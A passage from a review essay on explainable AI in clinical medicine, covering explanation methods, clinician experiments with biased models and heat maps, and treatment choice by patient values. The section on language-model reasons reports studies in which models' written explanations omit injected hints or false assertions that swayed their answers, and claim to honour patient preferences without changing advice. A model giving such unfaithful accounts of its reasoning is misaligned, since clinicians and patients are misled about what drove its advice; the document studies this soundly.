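No model misclassified a critical case, so all the misalignment came from the findings the models relied on. Sonna and Grastien extracted the critical properties from the training data by finding combinations that never occurred with a negative diagnosis, and they say such rules need careful validation. No doctor chose the properties, so these figures don't measure agreement with doctors.

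The breast cancer property is particularly doubtful, since smoother outlines normally suggest a benign tumour. The paper reports 357 positive cases, which matches the usual count of benign tumours in this dataset, so the labels may be reversed.

The test is also strict. A model fails if a second set of findings would justify the diagnosis equally well, though having two good reasons isn't really a fault. Sonna and Grastien propose a looser version, in which at least one explanation must include the critical property. This seems closer to what a doctor would want.

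### Patients who looked similar

A doctor may also want to know what happened to similar patients in the past. *Framework for Classifying Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Algorithms in Clinical Medicine* (Gniadek, Kang and colleagues, 2023) describes explanations that link a patient to groups of past patients. These explanations can draw on tables, scans or tissue samples, and can prompt the doctor to consider other diagnoses.

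The doctor's main task is to judge whether the comparison is valid. Two patients can match on age and blood tests but differ in something nobody recorded, such as frailty. The asthma problem arises here too. If she looked up ten earlier pneumonia patients with asthma, she would probably see that most of them survived. She could work out why only if the display also showed that they had been in intensive care.

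### Reasons written by a language model

Language models can give reasons in ordinary sentences, which sound much more like a colleague than a list of each input's share of the prediction does. But the model generates these reasons as text, so they may not be faithful, the term researchers use for explanations that describe what produced the answer.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) measure how faithfully a language model explains its answers. They use a second language model to change one concept in a question at a time, such as a patient's symptom or a person's age, and record how much the first model's answers change. They then count how often its explanations cite each concept. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two, so a model scores highly if it tends to cite the concepts that influence its answers.

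One study opens with an example about hiring a nurse. GPT-3.5 preferred a female candidate to a male one 74% of the time. When the two candidates' genders were swapped, it still preferred the woman 70% of the time, and its explanations never mentioned gender. The study also found that, on medical questions, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made misleading claims about which evidence had influenced their answers.

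Two studies use a simpler test: they remove a cited reason and see whether the answer changes. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each model listed up to five reasoning steps and quoted text from the question to support each one. Removing the text behind one step changed the answer only about 10% of the time. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) ran a similar test with six other models on 150 questions, and 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed.

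These percentages probably underestimate how many reasons mattered. In the invented sepsis model with an alert at 10%, removing either finding alone leaves the alert in place, so this test would count both as irrelevant, even though they are the only reasons for the alert. The same can happen with exam questions, which often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound.

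Bolla and colleagues found that cited concepts mattered less for correct answers (21%) than for incorrect ones (40%). They suspect shortcuts, but overlapping clues may also explain the result. A model may be right because several findings agree, so removing one may not change its answer, while a model that wavers between answers may switch after any edit. In their worked example, two of the three concepts they count as causal, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, are conclusions that don't appear among the patient's findings, so it is unclear what the researchers removed.

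Adding a misleading clue is a better test because researchers know what they added and can see whether the answer moves towards it. Afolabi and colleagues added a hint that named a wrong option, and the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude mentioned it in about half the cases.

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, tested three models on 8,627 questions, adding either a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong option or a bare assertion that the option was correct. GPT-5.4, the most advanced of the three, chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the fabricated claim and 49% of the time after the assertion.

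They then checked whether the models disclosed the added sentence in 1,153 of the questions. Some models produce a reasoning trace, in which they work through the question at length before writing the response. The models failed to mention the sentence in 2% to 19% of the traces but in 10% to 93% of the responses. GPT-5.4's responses left out the assertion 87% of the time, and in 61% of those cases the model had chosen the wrong option that the assertion pointed to. A doctor who uses a commercial system usually sees only the response, because the leading companies withhold the full trace.

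Real records contain misleading sentences. Linzmayer and Elhadad mention diagnostic errors that staff copy from one progress note to the next until the errors look like confirmed history. If one of these errors determines a model's answer, the written explanation may well omit it and list only the patient's symptoms.

A high faithfulness score can mean only that the explanations match the text the model was given. *Evaluating ChatGPT on Medical Information Extraction Tasks* (2026) rates 91% to 96% of ChatGPT's explanations as faithful in this sense. Such an explanation can describe a patient's notes accurately and still leave out what determined the answer.

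### The dispute over post-hoc explanations

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that post-hoc explanations cannot justify a decision about an individual patient, and they would put more trust in thorough validation. Even if an explanation shows how a model reached its output, it doesn't show that the doctor should accept that output.

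This is correct, but it applies equally to readable models. The additive pneumonia model shows why it gives a patient with asthma a low risk, but that explanation doesn't justify sending him home. Explanations are more useful for rejecting an output, such as a sepsis score that is high only because pain has made the patient's heart race. But the doctor can rely on them for this only if they are accurate, and accuracy is the greatest weakness of LIME, heat maps and written reasons.

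Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019) that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, and nobody would need the original. The argument works against LIME, which replaces the model with a simpler one, but not against every method. The shares of 14 and 10 and an abductive explanation all leave out most of the model, but they are exact.

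Rudin's recommendation to use readable models is stronger than her argument against the alternatives, at least for tabular data. In the readmission study, which had almost 4,000 inputs per patient, the additive model's AUROC was 0.7833, compared with 0.7835 for boosted trees. The recommendation is harder to follow for scans, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and a model with a separate curve for each pixel would be unreadable.

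The asthma case supports her less than it first appears to. SHAP did not exist in the 1990s, but if the researchers had been able to run it on their neural networks, it would probably have shown asthma lowering the predicted risk for patient after patient. The advantage of the additive model is that the whole effect of asthma is in a few graphs, where developers can see and change it.

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations are approximations but still defend them. One of their arguments is that people rely on human experts' explanations, even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgements either. The comparison is fair, but a doctor can question a colleague and often knows from experience how far to trust him. Hatherley and colleagues also cite an experiment in which heat maps made radiologists more accurate, and others in which explanations did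 not help or made things worse.

Another argument is that explanations help doctors justify their decisions when combined with information about how reliable the system is and how its developers built and tested it. That may be true, but most of the justification then comes from that information, which is close to Ghassemi and colleagues' original point.

The best argument from defenders of post-hoc explanations is that a simplified picture can be useful without being literally true, as many scientific models are. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin (2021), in which such explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. Hospitals can run a similar test before buying an explanation method. They can show doctors the explanation for one patient, change a finding, and ask them to predict the system's new output. If the doctors predict no better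 than they did without the explanation, it has not helped them understand the system.

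## Testing whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

A doctor may understand why a system gave its advice and still decide no better than she would have without the explanation. She may even decide worse if the explanation persuades her to accept advice she would otherwise have doubted. Official US guidance has called for explanations partly so that clinicians can catch a model's errors, and several research groups have tested whether clinicians do catch them.

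### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares clinicians' decisions with no advice, with advice alone, and with advice plus an explanation. If researchers leave out advice alone, they can't tell whether an improvement came from the explanation or from the advice. They also need the condition without advice to tell whether clinicians would have done better without the system.

The test must also include some wrong advice. Otherwise researchers can't observe over-reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is wrong. The invented figures below are for a yes-or-no diagnosis and an explanation that makes doctors more willing to accept any advice, right or wrong.

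| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors accept correct advice | 80% | 90% |
| Doctors accept wrong advice | 40% | 60% |
| Correct diagnoses if the system is always right | 80% | 90% |
| Correct diagnoses if it is right 90% of the time | 78% | 85% |
| Correct diagnoses if it is right half the time | 70% | 65% |

The explanation affects doctors in the same way throughout, but it raises accuracy only if the system is right more than two-thirds of the time. Overall accuracy therefore depends on the mix of cases the researchers chose, so they need to report results for right and wrong advice separately. They also need to distinguish accuracy from trust and confidence, because the doctors in this example would probably say they trusted the system more with the explanation, whether or not their diagnoses had improved.

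Wrong advice is harder to include in a test when a decision has no single right answer, as with the dose of a drug in intensive care. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* used six simulated sepsis cases with safe and unsafe recommendations. These were first tried out on other doctors, who agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time.

Another useful check is to give clinicians a faulty explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes this test in ten cases. The researchers shuffled the explanation's list of findings so that each finding appeared with another's contribution, and did not tell the clinicians. If clinicians do just as well with the shuffled list, the content of the explanation isn't what helps them. But the researchers combined dose accuracy and confidence into one score, which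 makes it hard to spot a doctor who has become surer without becoming more accurate.

### A model that diagnosed pneumonia from age

The experiment closest to this design is a vignette study, in which clinicians decide about written or simulated cases instead of treating real patients. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The cases were patients with acute respiratory failure. For each one, the clinicians saw the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

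Each clinician saw two cases without advice, then six with a model's predictions. According to the medical news site MDedge, they then saw one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The predictions came from a reasonably accurate model in three of the six cases and from models that the researchers had deliberately biased in the other three. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over.

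About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heat map showing which part of the X-ray the model was using. For the model biased by age, the map highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. A clinician who noticed this could have concluded that the prediction had little to do with the patient's lungs.

| Advice | Change from baseline accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
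| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model alone | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model alone | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased models did far more harm than the standard model did good, and the heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heat maps did not mitigate the harm, which is slightly stronger than their data allow. The confidence interval for the benefit runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heat maps may have slightly increased the harm or undone more than half of it, but they very probably did not undo all of it.

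Clinicians always saw the cases without advice first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparisons with this baseline. The comparison between clinicians with and without heat maps doesn't have this problem, because clinicians were randomly assigned to see the maps or not.

Sarah Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. In this experiment, while trying to diagnose the patient, they had to see that the map highlighted bone, realise that bone density does not indicate pneumonia, and then discount the prediction.

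### Prescribing for patients with sepsis

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. This decision has no known right answer. Each doctor saw 16 cases on a computer. Some cases came with no extra information, some with the doses that other doctors had prescribed, some with a dose recommended by the AI Clinician, and some with that recommendation and a simple display of which inputs had mattered most. The AI Clinician is a system that learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients.

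When doctors saw only the AI's dose, their fluid prescriptions differed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from prescriptions made without extra information. When they also saw the explanation, the difference was 85. Some of this difference would have arisen by chance, because different doctors saw a given patient in each condition and the researchers counted differences in either direction. Both differences were still statistically significant, but the explanation did not add to the AI's influence. Doctors spent about the same time on each case, 79 seconds with the dose alone and 83 with the explanation.

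Afterwards, the doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness. These ratings did not correlate with how closely each doctor had followed the explained recommendations. This is a serious problem for the many studies that ask clinicians whether explanations help them, because a doctor's opinion of an explanation may not show whether it affected what she prescribed.

The experiment measured how much the advice changed doctors' doses, but not whether the new doses were better. An explanation that leads a doctor to reject a bad dose has succeeded, even though she follows the system less. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a physical simulation that included unsafe recommendations. Physicians changed their prescription after seeing the AI's suggestion in 105 of 228 trials. Those whose first prescription was far from the average were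 not significantly more likely to accept an unsafe recommendation, so a hospital could not use unusual prescribing to identify the physicians who most need protection from unsafe advice.

Nagendran and colleagues also describe earlier experiments with wrong advice. In one on skin conditions, only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with the AI when it was wrong. In another, on choosing psychiatric drugs, explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations. In a third, on a non-clinical task, people followed advice more when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation made no difference. Having any explanation at all may have been enough to reassure them.

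### Chest X-rays, moles and brain scans

Explanations look more useful in image diagnosis, although some of the tests could not have detected over-reliance. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) analysed the diagnoses of 222 physicians working in radiology, internal medicine or emergency medicine. Each reviewed eight chest X-rays with written advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human radiologist. Sometimes the X-ray also had a mark showing where the abnormality was.

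The marks improved the accuracy of the internal and emergency physicians by 5.7% and that of the radiologists by 3.4%. Only the first result was statistically significant, and the paper's title reflects this. But this does not establish that the effect differed between the groups, which the statistical model did not test. The marks may well have helped both groups, and they seemed to help even the radiologists considerably on the hardest case.

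Every physician in this experiment received advice, all of it correct, so the experiment could not measure over-reliance or how the physicians would have done alone. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has the same limitation, and acknowledges using only correct advice, partly to keep the study short. Such experiments can show that an explanation helps clinicians recognise good advice, but an explanation that only made them more likely to follow any advice would give the same result.

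In the X-ray study, the marks improved physicians' accuracy but hardly changed their confidence. The AI label raised radiologists' confidence by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale but did not significantly improve their accuracy. A researcher who measured only confidence would have missed the benefit of the marks and might have credited the label instead.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) reported that explanations resembling a dermatologist's increased clinicians' trust and confidence. In a follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists assessed 16 images of melanomas and moles. Their balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and moles equal weight, was 2.8 percentage points higher with the explainable system than with a standard one.

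This is good evidence that advice with an explanation can help more than advice alone, but the effect is small. If half the images were melanomas, 2.8 points is less than one extra correct image for every two dermatologists. The researchers also tracked eye movements. Dermatologists fixed their gaze more often when a lesion was complex or when they disagreed with the system, which the researchers interpret as greater mental effort.

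A study of brain scans found no clear benefit from adding heat maps to explain an AI's predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes how 35 neurosurgeons read 25 scans without AI, then with its predictions, and then with both predictions and heat maps. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the heat maps, but the last increase was not statistically significant. If the researchers had compared only the first and last conditions, they could have reported that explainable AI improved accuracy by six points, even though 5.2 of those points came from the predictions.

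### How much of the evidence measures decisions

Most research on clinical explanations is less informative than these experiments. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 274 papers on healthcare applications. It excluded 84 because they had no user study, 39 because they did not evaluate the explanation, and 18 because the participants lacked relevant knowledge, such as people without medical training who judged breast cancer predictions. Further exclusions left 82 papers.

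Many studies that involve users ask for their opinions. The review of medical imaging rated only eight studies (15.7% of its total) at low risk of bias, and not all of these measured clinical decisions. One was a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heat maps highly for trust and understandability. Another randomly assigned 118 people who were not medical experts to three explanation methods. Counterfactual images did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction.

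*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 evaluations of explanations in clinical decision support. Explanations generally increased clinicians' trust and confidence in their diagnoses, but often required more mental effort. The typical study had fewer than 25 clinicians, too few to measure a small effect on accuracy. In an experiment with 457 clinicians, the confidence interval for the benefit of heat maps when the AI's advice was biased was about ten points wide. A similar experiment with 25 clinicians would have an interval roughly four times as wide, and could miss a large benefit or a large harm.

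Abbas, Jeong and Lee (2025) call *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, their review of 62 studies, a meta-analysis, but the studies were too different to pool, so the review gives no average effect. They report a lack of research that tests clinicians' trust, usability, or the accuracy of the explanations in real-world settings.

### When clinicians want an explanation

Interviews can show when clinicians would read an explanation, but not whether explanations improve their decisions. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care about a system that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead.

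The interviewees wanted explanations mainly for complex or unfamiliar cases. They saw less need for explanations in routine decisions such as allocating beds, ordering standard blood tests or giving pain relief. They expected junior staff to benefit more than senior staff, who would look at an explanation mainly when the system's output differed from their own judgment. They expected to need explanations less once they had seen the system perform well for a while.

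Half of the clinicians asked for short, simple, optional explanations. One said that anything slow to read would distract from the patient, and a senior nurse wondered whether people would want an explanation at all. The clinicians preferred trends in breathing rate or blood pressure to facts they already knew, such as how long the patient had been in hospital. Six wanted to know how certain the prediction was or whether it might be biased, which a list of contributing factors doesn't show.

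Rahman and colleagues also showed the interviewees two explanations of the same alert, produced by different methods. For one patient, the main factor in one explanation matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm, while nothing in the other did. The interviewees were not very worried by such differences as long as the alert was right. That is reasonable if the alert only prompts someone to examine the patient. But every alert in the exercise was correct, and clinicians on a ward don't know in advance whether an alert is correct.

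*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) asked 15 German specialists, mostly cardiologists, to compare SHAP, counterfactual and anchor explanations of the same prediction that a patient's heart failure was about to worsen. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first, largely because its coloured bars gave a quick overview. Anchors came last, and ten interviewees complained that the anchor's rule lacked relevance, often because they thought it stated the obvious.

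Some of what they liked is worrying. Ten of the 15 said that the SHAP chart agreed with their own clinical reasoning, but the chart can't correct a doctor's mistake if it agrees with her. Nine responded positively when asked what they could learn from it about the accuracy of the prediction. SHAP divides a wrong prediction among the inputs in the same way as a right one, so the chart doesn't directly show accuracy. A doctor can only use it to judge whether the factors look plausible.

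Six of the 15 also thought that counterfactuals could help them choose a treatment. Haas and colleagues rightly warn that this needs care, because a counterfactual is not a treatment target. Several interviewees misread the counterfactuals, which were separate scenarios, as a sequence of steps, even though they had received a short introduction to each method. Doctors who see these displays without an introduction would probably make more mistakes.

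### The most an explanation could add

An explanation may fail to improve decisions because it is poor or because there was little left to improve. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a test that separates these possibilities. They cite a meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions in general, which found that explanations did not significantly improve decision quality. About half of its 370 studies provided explanations.

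The test starts by specifying the decision, the possible states of the world, and the utility of each outcome. The researchers then calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would do on average. This person knows all the relevant probabilities and always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The most that better use of the information could add is

Δ = R(X) − R(∅)

R(X) is the ideal decision-maker's average score when she has all the information about each patient, and R(∅) is her score when she knows only how common the disease is.

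The formula has no term for the explanation because an ideal decision-maker would not need one. The software computes the explanation from the patient's data and the model's prediction, so she could work out everything in it from those herself. An explanation can help only because real doctors overlook information or weigh it badly.

In an example by Guo and colleagues, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while doing no biopsy always scores 0.5. Suppose that half of the patients have a 70% risk and half have a 10% risk. A doctor who can't tell them apart knows only that the average risk is 40%, so she does no biopsies and scores 0.50. An ideal doctor does biopsies only on the high-risk half and scores

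0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.60

Better use of the information could therefore add at most 0.10, bringing the score to 0.60. Suppose that real doctors score 0.57 with the model's prediction alone and 0.58 with an explanation. The explanation has added 0.01 out of a possible 0.03, which is a respectable result. If they had scored 0.51 with the prediction alone and 0.52 with the explanation, it would have added the same amount out of a possible 0.09, and the developers should look for a better explanation.

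Whether an explanation is useful also depends on how the doctor weighs a missed disease against an unnecessary procedure. The score of 0.5 for doing no biopsy means that a biopsy is worthwhile only when the risk is above 50%. A doctor with a threshold of 5% would do a biopsy on every patient in this example, so she would gain nothing from telling the two groups apart, and no explanation could improve her decisions.

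Guo and colleagues ran the first part of the test on hospital records and chest X-rays, again with a score of 0.5 for doing no biopsy. The information raised an ideal decision-maker's score by about 0.12, roughly 25% of her score without it. They then calculated how much each type of explanation would raise her score if she saw nothing else about the patient. The most similar earlier case raised it more than LIME or SHAP did, but every type raised it much less than the full information.

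No clinicians made decisions in this example, and the human experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalyse are not clinical. The method would also be difficult to apply at the bedside, because a doctor may know something that isn't in the data, such as the broken hip that is making her patient's heart race. She could then do better than the supposed maximum.

Even a rough version of the test helps interpret the clinical experiments. Clinicians would have kept their baseline accuracy of 73% if they had ignored the biased models, so a perfect warning could have recovered all 11 points they lost. The heat maps recovered about two, so they failed even though there was plenty to gain. The neurosurgeons were already 87.7% accurate with the AI's predictions, and some of their remaining errors may have been unavoidable from a scan, so their heat maps had less chance to help.

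### Why the results differ

Expertise probably matters, but its effect is unclear. The X-ray study suggests that less specialised doctors gain more from explanations, and the Australian interviewees expected the same of junior staff. Nagendran and colleagues found no clear link between years of experience and following the AI's doses, but they cite a radiology experiment in which specialists were considerably better than other doctors at rejecting poor advice. Less specialised doctors may therefore benefit most from good explanations and also be most at risk of being persuaded by bad ones.

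Time pressure is another possible cause. The intensive-care doctors took no longer to decide with an explanation than without one, so they may have barely looked at it. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that doctors who face one demanding decision after another may quickly form a habit of either using the explanation or ignoring it. Doctors on a busy ward have even more reason to do this. None of the three experiments on respiratory failure, sepsis dosing and chest X-rays varied how much time clinicians had, so they can't show how much it matters.

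An explanation may be more likely to improve a decision when the doctor can check it against the patient. A mark on an X-ray shows her where to look, and she can then see whether there is an abnormality. If a display shows that blood pressure strongly influenced a recommended dose, she can confirm the blood pressure but not that it justifies the dose. Several doctors in the sepsis experiment said that the factors on the display did not seem physiologically plausible, and they had no way to tell whether the factors reflected a new finding or a mistake.

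This would also explain why the heat maps helped so little when the models were biased, since they left the doctor to infer what was wrong. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. A direct test would be to give clinicians the same wrong advice with either a list of influential inputs or a claim they could verify in the scan or the notes, and count how often they rejected the advice.

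Reasons written by a language model would be interesting to test because a doctor can check the facts they cite but not whether those facts determined the answer. The experiments on respiratory failure, sepsis dosing and chest X-rays used heat maps, lists and marks, so their results may not apply to fluent prose.

Doctors may also fail to check even when they could. Haas and colleagues describe an experiment in which heat maps made radiologists more accurate overall, but also made them less likely to overrule the model when it was wrong. As in the invented figures, such an explanation is worth having if the system is usually right, but it could do more harm than good in a hospital where the same system is often wrong.

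## Fitting a recommendation to one patient's values

An explanation can help a doctor catch a wrong prediction, but to find out whether the recommended treatment suits her patient, she has to ask him. In a careful conversation, with or without software, she lays out the options and their likely outcomes, asks what he cares about, shows him how his answers change the recommendation, and lets him correct it.

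### Choosing between two treatments

In this invented example, a patient has two options:

| | Full recovery | Disability | Death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment A | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Treatment B | 75% | 5% | 20% |

These figures alone don't show which treatment is better, because B leads to more full recoveries and also to more deaths. The answer depends on how bad the disability would be for this patient. If full recovery has a value of 1, death a value of 0 and life with the disability a value of u, the expected values are:

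A: 0.60 + 0.35u

B: 0.75 + 0.05u

A is better if 0.30u > 0.15, that is, if u is above 0.5. For every 100 patients, switching from A to B means that 30 fewer have a disability, 15 more recover fully and 15 more die, so choosing B in effect exchanges the disability for an equal chance of full health or death.

| Value of life with the disability | Treatment A | Treatment B | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
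| u = 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.79 | A |
| u = 0.3 | 0.705 | 0.765 | B |

Few patients could give a number for u if asked directly, so decision analysts use a question called the standard gamble. The patient imagines that he has the disability for life and is offered a treatment that cures him with probability p and otherwise kills him. His u is the value of p at which he can't decide whether to take it. If he would take the treatment only when its chance of success was above 80%, his u is 0.8.

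He doesn't have to be exact. If he is sure he would refuse a cure with a success rate below 70%, A is better for him and the doctor can stop asking. Precision matters only when u is close to 0.5, and then the two treatments are almost equally good for him anyway.

The doctor should also check what happens if the probabilities are slightly wrong. If B actually caused disability in 10% of patients and death in 15%, the cut-off would rise from 0.5 to 0.6, and the recommendation for a patient with a u of 0.55 would change from A to B.

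The last step, correction, is easy to skip once a computer has produced an answer. A woman with a u of 0.3 may recoil when she sees that B carries a one-in-five risk of death. The question about an imaginary cure may have been too abstract for her to answer well, or she may want above all to be alive when her daughter finishes school, a goal the calculation left out. In either case, the doctor should change the inputs rather than persuade her to accept the result.

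Some patients don't want to deal with numbers. Gerdes (2025) says that an informed decision requires adequate explanation, but that respect for autonomy should not put the whole burden of a complicated choice on the patient. The doctor can ask such a patient what he hopes for and fears most, and work through the numbers herself.

A hospital can test whether a system helps patients choose in line with their values. Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest using value-congruence, a measure of how well patients' choices match their values. It comes from research on patient decision aids, the leaflets and programs that help people choose a treatment. In the example, the hospital could record each patient's u before the consultation, then compare how many patients with u well above 0.5 ended up with A with the system and without it.

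### Ranking treatments by survival

A system that ranks treatments by survival would put A first for every patient, because 95% survive with A and 80% with B. One that ranks them by full recovery would always put B first, so either system would be wrong for some patients.

McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, objects to fixed aims of this kind. Her example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that cancer specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering helped train. It sorted treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended), and ranked them by disease-free survival.

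She argues that such systems threaten shared decision-making, in which the doctor contributes medical knowledge, the patient contributes his values, and they choose together. The patient's own values don't determine the ranking. The display also doesn't encourage him or his doctor to see the choice as a matter of values, so they may assume the computer has worked out the right answer.

McDougall argues that the patient's values should shape the ranking from the start. The patient is free to discuss a finished list and pick the second option, but in her view that gives him a smaller role. She calls for "value-flexible" systems, which would rank treatments by the individual patient's goals and prompt doctors to ask about them.

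In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci makes three objections to McDougall. He says that Watson is machine learning and not AI, that machine learning is particularly well placed to take account of patients' individual values, and that McDougall fails to distinguish advice from decisions. He holds that respect for autonomy requires involving the patient in the decision but not in the evidence-based advice that comes before it.

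The objection about terminology doesn't affect McDougall's argument, because a ranking by survival ignores the patient's values whatever we call the software. The objection about what machine learning could do is close to her own view, since she also wants systems that adapt to the patient. In her reply, *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (McDougall, 2019), she says she sees both risks and opportunities in these systems.

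Di Nucci's distinction between advice and decisions is more serious. As he points out, doctors were steering patients long before computers did, and nobody has to follow a list. He also worries that including the patient's point of view would make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. But no ranking of A and B can be purely medical, because although the 95% survival rate with A is a medical fact, whether A is better also depends on u. A system can avoid the opacity by showing the probabilities first and then applying the patient's values in a separate step that the patient can see and change.

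### Language models and stated preferences

Language models seem to offer the flexibility McDougall wants, because a doctor can type in what her patient cares about. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested whether doing so changes the advice given by GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. It used two written cases based on notes about patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. One patient was on chemotherapy and had no primary care. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

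Basu added one of 12 patient statements to each case, or a note that the patient had stated no preference. The statements covered opposite preferences on six subjects: autonomy, quality versus length of life, risk, the burden of treatment, cost, and natural remedies. One patient, for example, preferred "the safest option even if potential benefit is smaller". Testing four models on two cases under these 13 conditions took 104 runs.

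Each model made a recommendation, rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5, and reported whether it had acknowledged the patient's values. Basu measured how far the rating moved from the model's rating for the same case with no stated preference. For eight of the 12 statements, he had decided in advance which way the rating should move. For example, a patient who put quality of life first should get less aggressive advice.

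| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average shift, in points | Statements with a shift in the expected direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 |

The models' self-reports listed the patient's preference as acknowledged every time there was one. Basu concludes that a model can acknowledge a preference without changing its advice, and that the acknowledgment can hide this. He is right about the danger, because a doctor who reads "given your wish to avoid side effects" will probably assume that the wish affected the advice.

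The experiment is weaker evidence of this than it looks. Basu told the models to integrate any stated preference explicitly, then asked them to mark "true" or "false" for whether they had acknowledged it, so frequent "false" answers would have been surprising. The models also rated how aggressive their own recommendations were, and no clinician checked whether the recommended treatments had changed.

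An unchanged rating isn't always a failure. Gemini's rating did not move when the patient put quality of life before length of life, but it had started at 2, so the advice may already have been gentle enough. When the patient wanted to live as long as possible, the rating rose by two points. DeepSeek's rating started in the middle of the scale and could move either way, which may partly explain its perfect score. Some advice, probably including an examination for chest discomfort, should also stay the same whatever the patient prefers.

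The paper describes the average shifts as 3% to 7% of the maximum possible, but on its own index they were 13% to 27%. These averages include four statements, on autonomy and the burden of treatment, that Basu did not expect to change how aggressive the advice was.

The starting points may matter more than the shifts. For the patient with chest discomfort and no stated preference, GPT-5.2 rated its advice 4, while Claude and Gemini rated theirs 2. A patient who says nothing about his values may therefore get different advice depending on which model his hospital bought. (Other researchers infer a fuller value profile, the relative weights on the four principles, from a model's decisions.)

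Basu then tried six remedies on GPT-5.2, using only the chest case:

| Remedy | Average shift, in points | Shifts in the expected direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.67 | 4 of 8 |
| List the patient's values before recommending | 0.58 | 4 of 8 |
| Score each treatment on several criteria | 0.92 | 5 of 8 |
| Describe the advice for a patient with opposite values | 0.92 | 4 of 8 |
| Give examples of how values should change advice | 0.92 | 4 of 8 |
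| Ask for a separate ethics review of the advice | 0.67 | 4 of 8 |
| Have the model report its own default leanings first | 0.92 | 5 of 8 |

None of the changes was statistically significant. The ethics review could not have improved the recommendations, because Basu recorded the reviewer's comments but did not feed them back to the model. It is still useful as a repeat of the original test. Two of the 13 ratings changed even though the instructions for the recommendation were the same and the settings were meant to produce identical answers each time. An improvement of one statement in eight could easily be random variation of this kind.

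A doctor can run her own version of the test in a minute by entering the case twice, with opposite preferences, and comparing the treatments the model recommends. If they are the same, she should ask whether that is because only one treatment makes sense or because the preference had no effect.

### The end-of-life tool at Hospital del Mar

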